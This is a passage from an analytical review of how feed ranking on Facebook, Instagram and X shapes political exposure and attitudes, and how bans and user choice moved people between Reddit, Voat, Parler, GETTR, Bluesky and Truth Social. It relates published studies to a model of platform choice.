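Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable change in political attitudes on any of eight measures, including dislike of the other party and extremity of views. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is conventionally considered small.

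Two of their other results bear more directly on platform choice. Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly, and users did not report turning to more like-minded media outside Facebook. In the illustration, a fall in h from 0.33 to 0.08 raises the reward of a balanced platform by 0.10 for people with μ at 0.7 and lowers it by 0.10 for people with μ at 0.3, so the responses of the two kinds of user may have cancelled out. It seems more likely that political posts are too small a share of what people see on Facebook for the mix of those posts to affect how long people stay.

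Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, tested a bigger change over the same three months by replacing some volunteers' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. On Facebook, these volunteers saw more content from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences. They also saw 15.2% more political content and 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources, but 43% less uncivil content, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics. Political attitudes and knowledge again did not change significantly.

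This time people did use the services less when they had the chronological feed. Those who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time a day than the average American monthly user, because the volunteers were keen users to begin with. Those with the chronological feed spent only 37% more, about a fifth less time than the first group. Fortune (2023) reports that they spent some of that time on TikTok, YouTube or other sites instead. A good ranking algorithm therefore works rather like a network effect, by giving users a non-political reason to stay.

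The comparison did not use Facebook's usual ranked feed, which affects the result for untrustworthy content. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 temporary changes to the ranked feed around the election, partly to hold back false claims of voter fraud. Using a separate dataset, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24% during the period when these changes may have applied. Guess and colleagues had found a share 40.9% lower on the ranked feed than on the chronological one, and the temporary changes could explain a good part of that gap.

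### What engagement ranking selects on X

Facebook's ranking in 2020 reduced the amount of politics that people saw, but the ranking on Twitter, which became X in July 2023, had a different effect. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each user, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all these posts in random order.

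The posts the algorithm picked expressed more anger than the newest ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and stronger partisanship (0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Overall, users slightly preferred the algorithm's posts to the newest ones, but they wanted its political posts less (0.18). Yet Twitter's internal tests had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed. So a feed can keep people on a platform with political posts they say they would rather not see.

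Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the posts by what each user said they wanted. The resulting feed was calmer, mostly because it contained fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents was about as common as before. In the terms of the illustration, this feed had a higher h. They had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a larger pool might have contained civil posts from opponents that users would have been happy to read.

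A newer audit suggests one reason people dislike the ranked feed. It covered 715 American users of X and found that the "For You" feed prioritizes posts that conflict with users' own values (24matins, *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère*, 2026). People argue with posts they dislike, and the ranking counts those replies as engagement (Petrova, *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values*, 2026). It therefore treats outrage as a sign of interest (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The effect was stronger for Democrats, although the exact reason is unclear (404 Media, *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026).

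In the learning model, disapproval drives people away. On X, replying angrily to a post can instead bring the user more posts like it. If those posts come from the other political side, a user on a balanced platform sees more opposing posts than friendly ones. With μ at 0.7, a user who sees 65 opposing posts for every 35 friendly ones gets a reward of 0.40, compared with 0.58 for the reverse proportion. At μ = 0.3, the two rewards are 0.00 and 0.42. A feed that shows people more opposing posts could therefore push them towards a friendlier platform, much as a membership tilted against them does. If the feed does this more to Democrats than to others, Democrats would have more reason to leave. But a post that conflicts with someone's values does not have to come from the other party, and the audit did not test whether anyone left.

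### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran their experiment without X's cooperation. In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked "For you" tab and a chronological "Following" tab. The researchers recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, randomly assigned each person to one of the tabs, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks that summer. A total of 4,965 people completed the experiment.

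Before the experiment, about three-quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed, X's default. In one test, some of the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed switched the algorithm on, and in the other, some of the 3,759 who had been using the ranked feed switched it off.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed on algorithm | Switched algorithm off |
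|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Found the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the algorithm on made people more likely to keep using X and moved their opinions to the right. They also gave higher priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations on an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any of these outcomes. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people identified with, or on how much more warmly they felt towards one party than the other.

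The last three columns of the table show very similar results after seven weeks for people who had used the algorithm all along, people who had switched it on and people who had switched it off. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' explanation that the algorithm changes whom people follow. Those who switched it on were more likely to start following conservative activists, and accounts that people follow stay in their feed when they return to the chronological tab. When the researchers checked the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on, they found 60% more posts from conservative accounts than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

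The opinion results mainly come from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. The sample was too small to test such differences reliably.

The researchers also compared the first 100 posts that participants would have seen on each tab. Posts in the ranked feed were much more popular, averaging about 13,200 likes against 2,800 in the other feed. The ranked feed had a smaller share of posts from news organizations (11.3% against 26.7%) and a larger share from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%). It also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1% against 14.6%), but only a slightly larger share of liberal posts (33.0% against 32.0%).

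X's ranking favoured the right in 2023, but participants still saw nearly two liberal posts for every conservative one. Conservative posts made up 5.4% of the political content in Democrats' chronological feeds and 9.3% in their ranked feeds, compared with 52.4% and 54.2% for Republicans and Independents together.

The change in mix would hardly have affected a Democrat's wish to stay, according to the reward formula. With μ at 0.7, the reward rises from 0.34 to 0.37, since a little more disagreement is welcome in such a one-sided feed. With μ at 0.3, it falls from 0.66 to 0.63. If X's feed drove left-wing users away in that period, it probably did so through the tone or choice of conservative posts rather than their number.

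These findings are specific to X in 2023, about a year before its owner, Elon Musk, publicly endorsed Donald Trump, and before most of the later changes in who uses the platform. Musk's ownership may not fully explain the tilt. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016.

### Why the results from Meta and X differ

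The results conflict less than they seem to, because switching off the algorithm had no political effect in either the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram or the experiment on X. When people on X switched off the ranked feed, the combined index moved 0.017 standard deviations to the right. The reported precision makes a shift back to the left of more than about 0.03 unlikely, which is only a quarter of the effect of switching the feed on. Neither project found an effect on hostility between the parties. The only clear political effect was on opinions about policy and current events among people who were new to the ranked feed, or at least had not been using it.

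By 2020, Facebook had been ranking users' feeds for years. If the ranking had shaped their networks of friends, pages and groups, three months without it would not undo that. Nyhan and colleagues similarly note that their own experiment could not capture the effects of earlier use. They add that showing people more like-minded content might have a larger effect than showing them less, but they did not test this because of the possible harm.

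The persistence explanation is plausible, but it is based on a test with only 1,206 people. They had chosen the chronological feed themselves, since X's default was the ranked one, and they were somewhat older and better educated than other participants. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and got the same results, but people who choose their own settings may also differ in ways that a survey does not record, such as a desire for control.

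Facebook's algorithm also reduced the amount of political content in people's feeds, while X's increased it from 46.5% to 50.2% of posts, and the extra posts leaned right. In the Facebook experiment, political content made up only 13.5% of people's feeds on average, so a change in ranking could affect far fewer political posts than on X. The emergency measures of late 2020 may also have made Facebook's ranked feed milder.

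Two more experiments in the Meta project had no measurable effect on political attitudes. One removed reshared posts, which cut political news by more than half, according to the Center for Social Media and Politics. The other reduced posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70%, according to *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. These results make it harder to attribute the lack of effects to the chronological feed alone.

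On X, re-ranking a narrower kind of content did change how people felt about the other party. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved posts up or down in people's feeds if they expressed anti-democratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party. The experiment included 1,256 American users during the 2024 election campaign, according to the news site The Decoder. An expert comment published by Science Media Centre Spain describes this as a direct challenge to the results of Guess and colleagues. But the chronological feed they tested changes many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. On Facebook, it showed people less incivility but more politics and more untrustworthy content.

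Experiments in which people quit Facebook provide a further check, because quitting also cuts them off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which quitting reduced polarization. Messing is more sceptical, because that study's measure of polarization included how much like-minded news people saw, and the result is not statistically significant without that component.

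### What the experiments leave open about leaving

Neither the Facebook experiments nor the X experiment measured whether users left for a platform that suited their politics better. Gauthier and colleagues asked people how much they used X, but not where else they posted, and their sample was too small to show whether the ranked feed kept Republicans on X more than Democrats. The data on TikTok and YouTube show that people who lose a ranked feed spend some of their time elsewhere, but not that the two political sides went to different places. Nyhan and colleagues' final sample excludes people who deleted their Facebook accounts before the researchers anonymized the data.

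The designs also leave out the part of the feed that matters most to the learning model, which is who sees a participant's own posts. Each experiment changed what participants read, but their friends' feeds stayed the same, so the participants' own posts had the same audience. A conservative who was shown more liberal posts would still have received much the same likes and replies, and in the model these reactions send people back to a platform or away from it.

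If a company changed the feed for everyone, the reactions would change too, and so might the posts. Milli and colleagues note that authors may learn to write whatever the ranking promotes, which researchers cannot detect by experimenting on scattered individuals. A better test would change the feeds of whole groups of connected users, such as everybody in one city or one set of online communities, and leave similar groups alone. Researchers could compare how many likes the political minority received in each group and how many of its members started to post on a rival service. Outside researchers could do this with a browser extension only if most of a community agreed to install it, because an extension alters only the screen of the person who installs it.

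## Bans and the fringe platforms of 2020: Reddit, Voat, Parler and Gab

In Banisch and colleagues' model, users can always return to the large platform. In 2020 and early 2021, companies took that option away from many people on the American right by closing their communities, suspending their accounts or, in Parler's case, cutting off an entire service. The platforms these people moved to were small and one-sided, like those the model predicts alongside a dominant mixed platform, but they may exist for a different reason.

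### r/The_Donald moves to its own site

r/The_Donald was a subreddit for Donald Trump's supporters, with nearly 800,000 users according to WHYY's *Reddit bans the_donald, forum of nearly 800,000 Trump fans, over abusive posts*. On 29 June 2020 the company banned it along with about 2,000 other subreddits, including the left-wing r/ChapoTrapHouse. Most of them were inactive, and only about 200 had more than ten daily users, as Axios' *Reddit bans The_Donald forum as part of major hate speech purge* (2020) reports. The company's explanation, quoted by Vanian (2020), in *Reddit bans r/The_Donald as it updates its policies about hate speech*, was that the forum consistently hosted and upvoted more rule-breaking content than average.

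By then most of the active members had already gone. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) traces the move back to 2017, when members first talked about leaving. In June 2019 Reddit quarantined the forum, which hid it from search results and put a warning in front of it. The moderators then built a backup site, thedonald.win, and advertised it at the top of the subreddit. People kept using the subreddit until 26 February 2020, when Reddit removed several moderators and stopped most members from posting. Large numbers then moved to the new site, which later took the name Patriots.win.

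Most members did not switch until they could no longer post on Reddit, although a platform with only their own side on it had been available for months. Reddit offered them a much larger potential audience, while the new site still had to attract one.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared the 120 days before the February restriction with the 120 days after it. They did the same for r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, which moved to its own site when Reddit banned it in November 2017.

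| Change after the move, relative to the earlier daily average | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| New members | −30% | −150% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

(A fall of more than 100% is possible here because r/Incels had been growing fast. The drop is measured from where its trend was heading, but expressed as a share of its earlier average.)

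Fewer people posted after the move, but posts per user rose because those who moved were already unusually active. The researchers matched 8,651 r/The_Donald users by identical usernames on both sites. These users had averaged 127 posts on Reddit in the 120 days before the move, against 37 for all members, and they typically posted about 43% less afterwards.

Toxicity did change after r/The_Donald moved. Among posts that mentioned the community's favourite targets, such as Democrats or leftists, the share that software rated highly toxic rose by 42%, then slowly declined. It also rose by about a third among the users with matching names, so the increase was not just a matter of who moved. r/Incels showed no significant rise. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the increase to the loss of Reddit's moderation. If they are right, the same people can sound more extreme on a small platform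 than they did on a large one, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

### Voat and the earlier Reddit bans

Voat was a copy of Reddit with very little moderation. It launched in 2014 and closed on 25 December 2020, and 113,000 users posted or commented there in that time (Mekacher and Papasavva, 2022, *I Can't Keep It Up*). It grew in jumps, each after a Reddit ban. The first came in June 2015, when Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, a forum for mocking fat people, and so many users moved to Voat that its servers crashed.

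Monti, Cinelli and colleagues (2023), in *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming*, compared that ban with Reddit's September 2018 ban of r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory. To estimate how many people moved to Voat, they measured the surge in new Voat users above the earlier trend and matched usernames between the two platforms.

- After the 2015 ban, 4% of r/fatpeoplehate's users left Reddit entirely and joined Voat, and 65% stayed on Reddit without joining Voat.
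- After the 2018 ban, the figures for r/GreatAwakening were 32% and 17%.

Monti and colleagues think that r/fatpeoplehate was a casual pastime for most of its users, while the QAnon forum r/GreatAwakening was part of its users' identity. On Voat, people from r/fatpeoplehate also joined general communities on subjects such as gaming and technology, while those from r/GreatAwakening mostly joined other conspiracy forums, which fits this view. Users in the platform model care about a single issue, so they resemble the QAnon followers much more than they resemble the average person who loses a subreddit. Even so, many QAnon followers stayed on Reddit. Of the matched users who remained active there, 70% turned up in r/The_Donald, which Reddit closed less than two years later.

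How often people talk about leaving a platform would be a misleading measure of how many have moved. Ahmed (2026) found in *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* that Voat's version of r/fatpeoplehate had 180 posts and comments in the 90 days before Reddit banned the subreddit and 46,750 in the 90 days starting with the ban. The share that mentioned moving from Reddit fell from 3.8% to 0.6%, as the people who had arrived talked about other things.

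The newcomers also affected people who had come to Voat for ordinary reasons. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues, 2025) followed six of its general communities, on subjects such as jokes, games and technology. Average toxicity roughly doubled between late 2015 and mid-2018, while Reddit's equivalent communities hardly changed. Few newcomers became central figures, but there were many of them and they mostly talked to one another. Meanwhile, the number of regular users who had joined before the latest ban fell from about 800 to about 200.

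This looks like the tipping that Schelling described, in which new arrivals change a place until the earlier residents leave. But Tomašević and colleagues could not see why people stopped posting, and any site loses some old members. They measured toxicity, not politics, so some long-standing users may have agreed with the newcomers' opinions but left because of the tone.

### Nine platforms in the 2020 election

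The bans were one reason the right had several small platforms by the 2020 presidential election. *Ideological Fragmentation of the Social Media Ecosystem* (Di Martino and colleagues, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2025) studies 117 million links from that year's posts on nine platforms: Facebook, Twitter, Reddit, YouTube, Gab, Parler, Voat, BitChute (a video site with light moderation) and Scored (a Reddit-like site that hosts communities banned elsewhere).

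The paper counts how often users of each platform linked to each of the others, and divides this by the number expected if users of every platform linked to a given platform at the same rate. If Gab's users post 100 links and a tenth of all links lead to Twitter, the expected number is 10, so 30 links to Twitter would give a ratio of 3. Twitter received more links than expected from every other platform. The fringe platforms linked heavily to one another and received fewer links than expected from the mainstream ones. On a combined score of importance in this network, BitChute (0.18) and Gab (0.16) ranked above Twitter (0.14). This doesn't fit well with the paper's summary, which describes fringe platforms as peripheral. The score corrects for size, so Gab's result means that it mattered a lot for such a small platform.

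The study used Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that rates news outlets for bias and accuracy, to work out what share of links to news sites led to questionable ones.

**Spread of users' politics.** Each rated news site got a score from −1 (extreme left) to +1 (extreme right). Each user who had shared at least ten links to rated sites got the average of those sites' scores. The variance of these averages measures how far apart a platform's users are politically. It would be 0.16 if half the users were at −0.4 and half at +0.4, and 0.04 if they were at −0.2 and +0.2.

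| Platform | Links to questionable sources | Variance of users' leaning | Where the users stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 15% | 0.16 | One group on the left, one on the right |
| Twitter | 16% | 0.16 | One group on the left, one on the right |
| YouTube | 14% | 0.19 | Widely spread |
| Reddit | 3% | 0.04 | Left |
| BitChute | 22% | 0.17 | Mostly right |
| Voat | 42% | 0.10 | Mostly right |
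| Parler | 63% | 0.06 | Right |
| Gab | 65% | 0.06 | Right |
| Scored | 78% | 0.04 | Right |

The figures of 0.16 on Facebook and Twitter and 0.04 to 0.06 on Gab, Parler and Scored fit the pattern expected when one-sided platforms surround a dominant mixed one, although here there are two dominant platforms. Several of the other figures need careful interpretation.

Reddit's figure of 0.04 comes from a single subreddit, r/politics, because most Reddit posts are bare links and a keyword search would not have worked. Di Martino and colleagues conclude that Reddit functions more like an echo platform than other mainstream services do. Their data support this for r/politics, but a 2019 sample from r/The_Donald would presumably have made Reddit look equally uniform on the right. They also sampled Voat and Scored through selected political communities. On Scored, about 99% of the collected links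 came from one community, the successor to r/The_Donald, and 58% of Scored's links led to Patriots.win, the same forum under another address. Scored's low variance therefore partly reflects one community linking to itself.

BitChute was mostly right-leaning despite its variance of 0.17. Only about 12% of the users scored there leaned left, and they posted fewer links than the others. The model's measure counts the users on each side, which gives a platform opinion of about +0.76. The variance is high because the few left-leaning users have scores far from everyone else's. The scores also cover people who upload videos, not those who watch them. On Voat, far-right communities posted most of the links to left-leaning news, probably to mock it, which makes Voat's users look more varied than they were.

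### Parler's rise and removal

Gab and Parler were the two best-known fringe alternatives to Twitter. Gab opened to the public in 2016, does almost no moderation and became a refuge for people banned elsewhere, according to *Understanding the Use of the Term “Weaponized Autism”*. Parler, which launched in 2018, grew more through people choosing to join. *An Early Look at the Parler Online Social Network* (2021) links its growth spurts to outside events. In June 2019, many users from Saudi Arabia joined to protest what they called censorship on Twitter. In 2020, when Twitter began to put warnings on Trump's posts about the George Floyd protests, Parler launched a "Twexit" campaign to get people to switch. Most of these people disliked how Twitter treated Trump, whom they supported, but had not been banned themselves.

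After the election in November 2020, the share of Americans using Parler on a given day rose more than sixfold. It peaked at 3.5% of people in a panel of phone users after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google and Apple then removed Parler from their app stores, and on 11 January Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler was offline until 25 February.

Horta Ribeiro, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2023), in *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users' activity on fringe social media*, used this gap as an experiment. Using data from people who let the Nielsen Company record their browsing, they compared those who had used Parler in December with similar people who had used other fringe platforms instead. While Parler was down, its users' chance of visiting another fringe platform on a given day rose by 10.9 percentage points on computers and 15.9 on phones, relative to the comparison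 group. Their total use of fringe platforms did not fall significantly, and their use of mainstream ones did not change significantly.

The learning model would have predicted something else. Under the softmax rule, when one option disappears its users spread over the remaining options in proportion to how often they already chose them, so most of Parler's visits should have gone to the large platforms. Real users seem to have treated Gab and Rumble, a video site, as close substitutes for Parler and Facebook as a different sort of thing. (Someone who already visited Facebook every day could not show a rise on this measure, however, so some extra mainstream use may have gone unseen.)

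Parler came back with stricter rules. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) finds that toxicity then fell among its existing users, though they shared more links to questionable sources. The fall fits the explanation for r/The_Donald's rise in toxicity, since in both cases toxicity changed with the strictness of the rules.

### Who moved when Twitter banned Trump

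Twitter's ban of Trump on 8 January 2021 shows how a ban affects people who keep their own accounts. In *Deplatforming Donald Trump influences platform migration between Twitter and alternative sites*, Wei and Yang (2025) studied the desktop browsing of 12,400 American Twitter users from 1 January to 18 February, leaving out the two days around the Capitol attack. Their list of alternative sites had 17 social platforms, such as Gab, BitChute and Telegram, and 11 news sites, such as Breitbart.

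On average, Twitter use did not change immediately, but its rising trend turned into a very slight decline. Visits to the alternative sites jumped by about 6%, then faded at a rate that, by Wei and Yang's estimate, would have erased the increase after about 39 days, roughly the end of the study.

The averages combine groups that responded differently to the ban. People who often read left-leaning news used Twitter more right after it, while readers of right-leaning news turned to alternative social platforms. Added up across those platforms, the share of right-leaning news readers visiting on a given day rose by 8.9 percentage points, and by 12.3 points among those who had read at least ten pages of right-leaning news in the first days of January. No alternative platform was among the biggest gainers for readers of left-leaning news. The people who took up alternative sites did not, on the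 whole, use Twitter less.

Amazon removed Parler during the same period, so some of the new visitors to Gab and Rumble probably came from Parler. To partly account for outside events, Wei and Yang compared Twitter users with YouTube users in the days before YouTube acted against Trump, and got similar results. They had no data from phones, where most of Parler's growth occurred.

A fading effect also fits what happens to banned celebrities. *Deplatforming Norm-Violating Influencers on Social Media Reduces Overall Online Attention Toward Them* (2024) concludes that bans reduce the total online attention these influencers receive, even though some followers move with them to the new site.

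### Choice and expulsion compared on Gettr

The clearest way to separate choice from expulsion is to compare similar people on the same small platform, some of whom can still use the large one. In *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media*, Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli (2023) did this with GETTR, which launched in July 2021, comparing 454 verified users whom Twitter had banned with 1,588 who still had Twitter accounts. The two groups posted about similar subjects and had the same audience.

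On an average day, 53% of the banned users were active on GETTR. Among those who had joined GETTR but still had Twitter accounts, 10% were active on GETTR and 69% on Twitter. This second group kept posting mainly on Twitter, where many people disagreed with them, even though almost everybody on GETTR agreed with them.

The reward formula gives the same pattern. Suppose a user with a diversity weight of 0.7 and β at 8 values a balanced large platform at 0.7, a small friendly one at 0.3 and silence at 0. With all three options, this user picks the small platform about 4% of the time. If the large platform bans them, they pick the small one 92% of the time, although their preferences are the same and they are worse off. The real gap, 10% against 53%, is smaller, perhaps because people can visit two platforms in a day and because a banned user can also go to Telegram, Gab or nowhere. The banned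 users may also have been more committed from the start, but Mekacher and colleagues could not read their deleted tweets to check this.

Events on GETTR in January 2022 support the same reading. The podcaster Joe Rogan joined on 2 January, many people followed him there, and he quit ten days later. Half of the ordinary users who registered that month became inactive within 68 days, compared with 216 days for those who had joined at the launch. Banned users who had joined at the launch did not leave faster after Rogan quit.

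Mekacher and colleagues also found that users with both accounts were more toxic on Twitter, especially when they mentioned opponents, and suggest that access to opponents is part of Twitter's appeal for the far right. This preference for mixed company differs somewhat from the one in the model. The model's users like a platform best when it is evenly balanced, whereas a person who enjoys attacking opponents might be just as happy when outnumbered.

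The model gives a fairly good description of people who joined Parler or GETTR while keeping Twitter. They visited the new platform now and then, or for a few weeks, and most of their activity stayed on Twitter. The model gives a poor description of people who used r/The_Donald's successor or Voat's QAnon forums, and of GETTR users banned from Twitter. These people visited every day because they had lost the alternative, and their platforms grew in sudden jumps on dates that companies chose.

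Expulsion also explains better why these platforms were nearly all on the right. In the model, either side is equally likely to supply a small platform's users. In practice the right lost more accounts and more often regarded moderation as censorship. (The nine-platform study cannot settle the point, since it chose its fringe platforms from those known for hosting far-right content and would have missed a small left-wing one.)

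The bans fell far short of making Twitter one-sided. In the model, at a diversity weight of 0.7, a minority does better elsewhere once it makes up less than 30% of a platform's posters. A balanced platform would have to expel about 57% of one side to push it below that share. Wei and Yang cite an estimate that Twitter suspended about 0.23% of active link-sharing accounts in January 2021. Those accounts had influence far out of proportion to their number, but the model's tipping point depends on how many posters each side has.

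Elon Musk's amnesty for suspended accounts in late 2022 restored about a third of the banned users in the GETTR study. This could have been a good test of whether only the bans had kept them on GETTR, since users who had come to prefer it should have stayed while the others went back to posting mainly on Twitter. Mekacher and colleagues could not follow them, because Twitter had ended researchers' access to its data.

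## How Twitter's public divided between X, Bluesky and Truth Social

Musk's amnesty brought some banned right-wing users back to Twitter at about the time left-wing users began to leave. Most of the people who left this time did so by choice, so their moves are a better test of Banisch and colleagues' model than the bans of 2020.

### From Mastodon to Bluesky

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and many of the first people to leave tried Mastodon. Meta opened Threads, a text-based service, in July 2023. Bluesky, which Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey had helped to start, opened to the public in February 2024. By that September, many people had found Mastodon too technical, according to The Irish Times (2024), and those leaving X mostly went to Threads or Bluesky. X's daily users in the UK had fallen from 8 million to about 5.6 million in roughly a year, and more than a third of that loss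 came after the riots there that summer. Over a similar period, X lost about a fifth of its active users in the US.

Many people joined Bluesky after Trump won the November 2024 election with Musk's support. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) describes a Pew Research Center study of 500 "news influencers", people who comment on current affairs to an audience of 100,000 or more. The share with a Bluesky account roughly doubled, from 21% before the election to 43% in March 2025. By then, 69% of those on the left had an account, compared with 15% of those on the right.

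However, three-quarters of the left-leaning influencers still had an account on X. Among all influencers, 83% of those on X posted there at least four days a week, while 48% of those on Bluesky did not post regularly. The academics who joined Bluesky and the Twitter users who tried Mastodon had done much the same, opening a second account without closing the first.

### News links on six platforms

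For their study of platform sorting, Di Martino and colleagues collected posts about the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections that linked to news sites. Their data covered both elections for Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and Twitter, but only 2024 for Bluesky and Truth Social. They took each news site's political leaning from Media Bias/Fact Check, as in their study of nine platforms.

Twitter changed the most. The share of its news links going to left-wing sites fell from 16% to 10%, and the share going to left-centre sites fell from 48% to 34%, taking their combined share from nearly two-thirds to less than half. Right-leaning content rose by 11%, and the share of links to questionable sites rose from 18% to 30%.

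The other three older platforms changed less. Reddit, again represented only by r/politics, stayed on the left. Centrist sites rose from 9% to 17% of the links on YouTube. Their share also roughly doubled on Facebook, but mainly because links to other sites fell even more than links to centrist ones. Bluesky users linked mostly to left and left-centre sites, while Truth Social users linked mostly to right and far-right ones. Questionable sites received only 3% of the links on Bluesky, compared with 80% on Truth Social.

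Di Martino and colleagues then compared each side's share of the links with its share of the likes, replies and other reactions:

engagement ratio = share of a platform's engagement / share of its links

If right-wing sites get 10% of the links on a platform and 15% of the engagement, their ratio is 1.5. A few very popular sites could produce such a ratio by chance, so the researchers shuffled the political labels among the news sites 1,000 times, keeping each site's links and engagement the same, to see how unusual the real ratio was.

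| Platform | Whose news got more engagement than its share of links | Similarity to the same platform in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | The right's in 2020, the left's in 2024 | 0.80 |
| Reddit | The left's | 0.72 |
| Facebook | The right's | 0.66 |
| Twitter/X | The left's in 2024 | 0.48 |
| Bluesky | Right-leaning news got less than its share | No 2020 data |
| Truth Social | Roughly proportional, as nearly all the news was right-wing | No 2020 data |

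In 2024, left-wing news still earned a larger share of engagement on X than its share of links, which does not fit a simple account of the left losing its audience there. Some of that engagement was probably hostile, because the 2024 figures for X include quote posts, which people often use to attack the original. Famous left-wing journalists may also have kept their audience on X while ordinary left-wing users lost theirs, which this comparison would not show because it adds up everyone's reactions.

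The last column of the table compares which news sites people reacted to on each platform. Di Martino and colleagues took the 20 sites with the most engagement on each platform, 79 sites in all, and calculated the cosine similarity between platforms. This is 1 if users of both platforms divide their engagement among the sites in the same proportions, and 0 if they react to entirely different sites. For example, if the *New York Times* gets 60% of the engagement on two platforms, and the other 40% goes to CNN on one and to Fox News on the other, the similarity is about 0.69.

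In their taste for news, Bluesky's users in 2024 were closer to Twitter's users in 2020 than X's users were. Bluesky's similarity to Twitter in 2020 was 0.61, the highest for any two different platforms, while X's was only 0.48.

Most people who regularly shared news links on Twitter in 2020 leaned left. On X in 2024, the left-leaning group was smaller and the right-leaning group larger, so X was more evenly divided than Twitter had been. Di Martino and colleagues note that X and Bluesky combined in 2024 look much like Twitter in 2020. They describe this comparison as qualitative, and it depends on how much weight Bluesky is given. Their data include 23,431 people who shared at least five rated links on X in 2024 and only 4,353 on Bluesky.

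By the 2024 election, X had lost its left-wing majority and become more politically mixed, but it was not an echo platform of the right. Bluesky and Truth Social were small and one-sided.

### Did the users change their minds?

Di Martino and colleagues checked how far changes of opinion could explain Twitter's move to the right by following 6,786 people who had posted there at least ten times in both election years.

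| Leaning in 2020 | On the same side in 2024 | Expected from random variation |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 96.2% | 90.9% |
| Right | 87.4% | 88.1% |

Few users switched sides. About 13% of right-leaning users moved to the left, and about 4% of left-leaning users moved to the right. Switching could therefore have moved this group to the right only if left-leaning users outnumbered right-leaning ones by more than 3.3 to 1, and even then only slightly. The change in Twitter as a whole must have come mostly from who joined, who left and how much each person posted, which supports Banisch and colleagues' decision to keep opinions fixed.

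The comparison with random variation is less informative than it looks because the simulated noise was too large. The researchers added noise to each user's 2020 average that was as large as the spread of that user's single posts, but an average of ten or more posts varies much less than a single post. If the posts are independent, two such averages would typically differ by chance by less than half that amount. With less noise, the simulation would have predicted fewer switches, so right-leaning users might turn out to be less stable than chance would suggest.

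These results also have other limits:

- **Sample size.** The Twitter data shrank from 69.6 million rated links in 2020 to 1.45 million in 2024, and the number of people sharing them fell from 3.6 million to 220,000. Facebook's data shrank as well, and came from a different research tool.
- **Politics inferred from links.** People who never share news have no score, and people who share an article to mock it get the wrong one.
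- **Stayers only.** The 6,786 users all remained on Twitter. The study did not follow anyone from Twitter to Bluesky or Truth Social, so it can't show that the people missing from one platform are the people who turned up on another.
- **Timing.** The data for X end around Election Day and so miss the departures that followed it, while the data for Bluesky run to the end of December. Di Martino and colleagues report nearly identical results when they use the same period for all platforms.

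They accept that their data do not support strong claims about what caused the sorting.

### Visitors and posters

Surveys can include people who never share a link. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of a representative sample of US citizens. The data come from interviews with 7,449 people after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 election. Respondents reported which platforms they used, how they had voted, and, for Facebook and Twitter, how often they visited and how often they posted about politics.

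Törnberg measured the balance between Democratic and Republican voters on Twitter by counting each user once, by giving more weight to people who visited often, and by giving more weight to people who posted often about politics. In 2020 Democrats led on all three measures, and by about 45 percentage points on posting. In 2024 the user base was close to parity, leaning slightly to the Democrats, but Republicans had a modest lead in posting, a swing of about 50 points since 2020. Facebook moved only slightly towards Republicans.

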